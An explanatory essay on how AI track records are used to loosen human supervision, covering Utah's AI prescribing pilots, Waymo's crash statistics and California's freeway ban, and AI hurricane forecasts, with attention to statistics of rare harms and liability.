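Meeting the requirement of no serious adverse events is very weak evidence of safety with so few patients. By the formula for rare harms, zero serious harms in 100 patients rules out only rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. With 500 patients, that limit falls to 0.6%, or one patient in 167. An AI that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, an alarming rate for an acne cream, would still have a 90% chance of harming none of the first 100 patients and a 61% chance of harming none of the first 500. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients. The first 100 cases are also weak evidence of how safe the AI is on its own, since the two physicians would stop some of its mistakes.

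Most of the evidence that Utah's pilot is safe comes from what doctors already know about the drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI can't prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or severely affected. The office says it demands more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

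The agreement target is a better test, because disagreements are common enough to measure. If physicians agreed with the AI only 90% of the time, it would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements out of 100. But the physicians see the AI's choice before they judge it, which may make them more likely to accept it, and they could make the same mistakes. The target also allows physicians to disagree with 20 of the 400 prescriptions in the second stage, when patients will already have the medicine.

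The monthly sample will be poor at finding rare errors. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them is dangerously wrong, the sample will include a dangerous prescription only once every ten months on average. The separate review of side effects should catch some of these errors sooner, provided patients report their side effects.

### How slowly supervision can fall

Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions in Utah, started earlier and has had a harder time. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers a letter of complaint from 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board, who wanted the state to suspend the pilot. The state kept it going, but in November a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026).

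The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to send the state a monthly report listing how many renewals the AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and any harm the company learns of. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The agreement rate therefore covers only the cases that were easy enough for the AI to decide. This is like a surgeon's record that leaves out difficult patients, except that here those patients still get a doctor, which is how the pilot should work. But the agreement rate would be a bad guide to how the AI would do if the company let it decide more of the difficult cases.

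The state has also limited how far a good record counts. Doctronic could originally move to the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total. It now needs 250 within each group of medicines, so good results with one kind of drug no longer count towards independence with another. Even 250 cases without harm rule out only harm rates above 1.2%. Legion Health, which also handles refills, must meet stricter agreement targets than Nolla. The Utah Department of Commerce requires over 98% agreement on Legion's first 250 cases, then over 99% on the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards. A higher target makes sense because renewing a prescription that a doctor has already chosen should be easier than choosing one.

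### Who pays if the prescription is wrong?

A good record doesn't reduce what Nolla owes an injured patient. Under its contract with the state, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), patients can still seek legal remedies for physical harm. Nolla also can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. Before enrolling anyone, it must have malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside its own means of paying.

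Each prescription also goes out under a human physician's licence. In *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, an analysis of the Doctronic pilot, the law firm Sheppard Mullin considers liability for the AI's decisions unsettled and suggests that the insurance terms may influence later court rulings.

If something goes badly wrong, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having physicians review every prescription. So an AI system that took months to gain independence can lose it in a day. The company's liability stays the same throughout.

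Utah may soon impose stricter rules on the company. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law that the state posted on 24 November. It defines "meaningful review" as a clinician checking the particular output for the particular patient before the patient receives it. Checking a sample or checking afterwards doesn't count, so Nolla's AI would work without meaningful review from its 101st patient. Patients could sue whoever controls such a system as if it were a health care provider, and could recover the full amount from any responsible party. No agreement with the state could waive malpractice liability. Under this draft, a good record would let a company remove physicians from the decision, but the company would then be liable for it.

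An AI system's record may also affect who wins in court. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment at Brown University in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. With no AI in the story, 56.3% sided with the patient. This rose to 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed, but was 48.8% when participants also read that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. People seem willing to excuse a doctor for overruling an AI with a poor record, at least when they read a short written case and reach a verdict alone.

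### How Waymo compares its cars with people

A driverless car acts on its own decisions instead of giving advice that a person can accept or reject, so its record directly shows the results of those decisions. Most of the people it could injure are not its customers and have never looked at its record, so a regulator has to review the record for them.

Waymo said in September 2026 that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). The company puts the reduction at 82%, which implies about 185 actual crashes, compared with about 1,025 expected from human drivers.

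The first number is a count, and the second is an estimate. Kusano and other Waymo researchers describe the method in a 2025 paper on the first 56.7 million miles. They take the number of human crashes in police records for the cities where Waymo operates and divide it by the distance people drive there. They raise the result to allow for minor injuries not reported to the police. They also give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars spend most of their time, since a mile downtown is riskier than a mile in a quiet suburb. Waymo's own total includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

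Each adjustment can be disputed. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through than data on human ones. But even if the estimate for human drivers were twice as high as it should be, Waymo would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes.

### What insurers add

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that US car insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. Waymo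 had only about 64 crashes in total, so chance may explain some of the variation between cities, but the overall figure may not apply in San Francisco.

Insurance claims are better evidence of fault than crash counts, because a liability claim comes from someone outside the company who thinks the car's owner should pay. In 2024 Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with what Swiss Re would have expected from human drivers. Waymo had nine property damage claims when 78 were expected, and two injury claims when 26 were expected. Two claims is a small number, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is a 72% reduction in injury claims. Waymo took part in the study, and both injury claims were still open at the time, but an insurer loses money if it gets such figures wrong.

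### Why California still closed the freeways

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department said cars had kept driving into construction zones even after Waymo took corrective action. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time that year that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California.

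Waymo said the incidents at the construction site caused no collisions or injuries, so they did not add to its count of injury crashes, even if they endangered anyone working on the road.

The average also covers many kinds of road. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 areas. If 5% of the crashes expected of human drivers were on freeways, Waymo could have twice as many crashes there as people would, and 92% fewer everywhere else, and still report 82% fewer overall. Nobody has shown that its cars are worse than people on freeways, but the overall figure doesn't rule it out.

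Waymo's cars also run much the same software, so they tend to make the same errors, and three of them entered the same closure. Until engineers fix the fault, every car in the fleet may repeat it. Another hundred million miles on ordinary streets wouldn't show whether the repair had worked. Driving the cars past construction sites on a closed track would be a better test. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* says the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

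The ban could still cause more injuries than it prevents. If the cars are also safer than human drivers on freeways, passengers who switch to a human driver are now at greater risk. The department had to weigh that risk against a known fault that it could not yet measure.

Waymo's good record hasn't freed it from liability. California's Vehicle Code requires companies to show that they can pay $5 million in damages before they test or operate self-driving cars on public roads, however few crashes those cars have had.

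Adviser records have the same weaknesses and will usually need more checking than Waymo's, because the harm from bad advice may appear years later or go unnoticed, while a crash is obvious within seconds.

### Hurricane forecasts

The Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. It already kept the kind of record Utah is trying to build. Every year it publishes the errors of its official forecasts and compares them with those of a simple baseline that relies on past storms and the current storm's movement.

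DeepMind's model did well immediately. Ars Technica published preliminary figures for the 2025 Atlantic season from Brian McNoldy, a researcher at the University of Miami. The model's five-day predictions of a storm's position were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main American physics-based model. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, used a tougher benchmark, the centre's official forecasts. Up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths better than those forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and had predicted their strength about as well. A season contains few storms, and repeated forecasts of the same storm tend to share errors, so these margins could shrink.

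AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the centre ranks the model among its best tools. The centre still doesn't simply publish the model's forecast. In October 2025, as Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica, the centre's forecaster Philippe Papin wrote that about 40 of the model's 50 simulations showed the storm reaching Category 5, the highest level. *The Guardian* later reported that he had predicted unusually rapid strengthening, partly because of the model, but had said he wasn't ready to forecast Category 5 yet. Melissa hit Jamaica as a Category 5 storm.

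His caution reduced accuracy somewhat in that case, but there are good reasons to consult weaker models too. Suppose the best model's typical error is 70 miles and another's is 100. If their errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the better model about two-thirds of the weight and has a typical error of about 57 miles. The benefit shrinks as the errors become more correlated, and disappears once the correlation reaches 0.7.

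If a storm forecast is wrong, the people in the storm's path usually bear the loss. US law already protected human weather forecasters from most such claims, so the AI model didn't replace any liability. Within a single season, its record gave forecasters a reason to rely on it.

### Did the records change the price of liability?

In Utah and California, an AI system's record determines how much it may do without supervision, but the company is still liable for harm the system causes. The record could also affect the company's insurance premiums, since an insurer can charge less to cover a safer system.

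Waymo's record is long enough for that, because Swiss Re could compare Waymo's claims with those of human drivers and find a difference too large to be luck. Nolla's record of 500 patients without serious harm is too short, because an insurer that looked only at that record could not exclude a serious-harm rate of 0.6%. If each serious injury led to a payment of $500,000, claims at that rate could average $3,000 per patient, about fifty times the $60 a year that Nolla charges. Any insurer willing to cover the company at an affordable price must be relying on what doctors know about acne creams.
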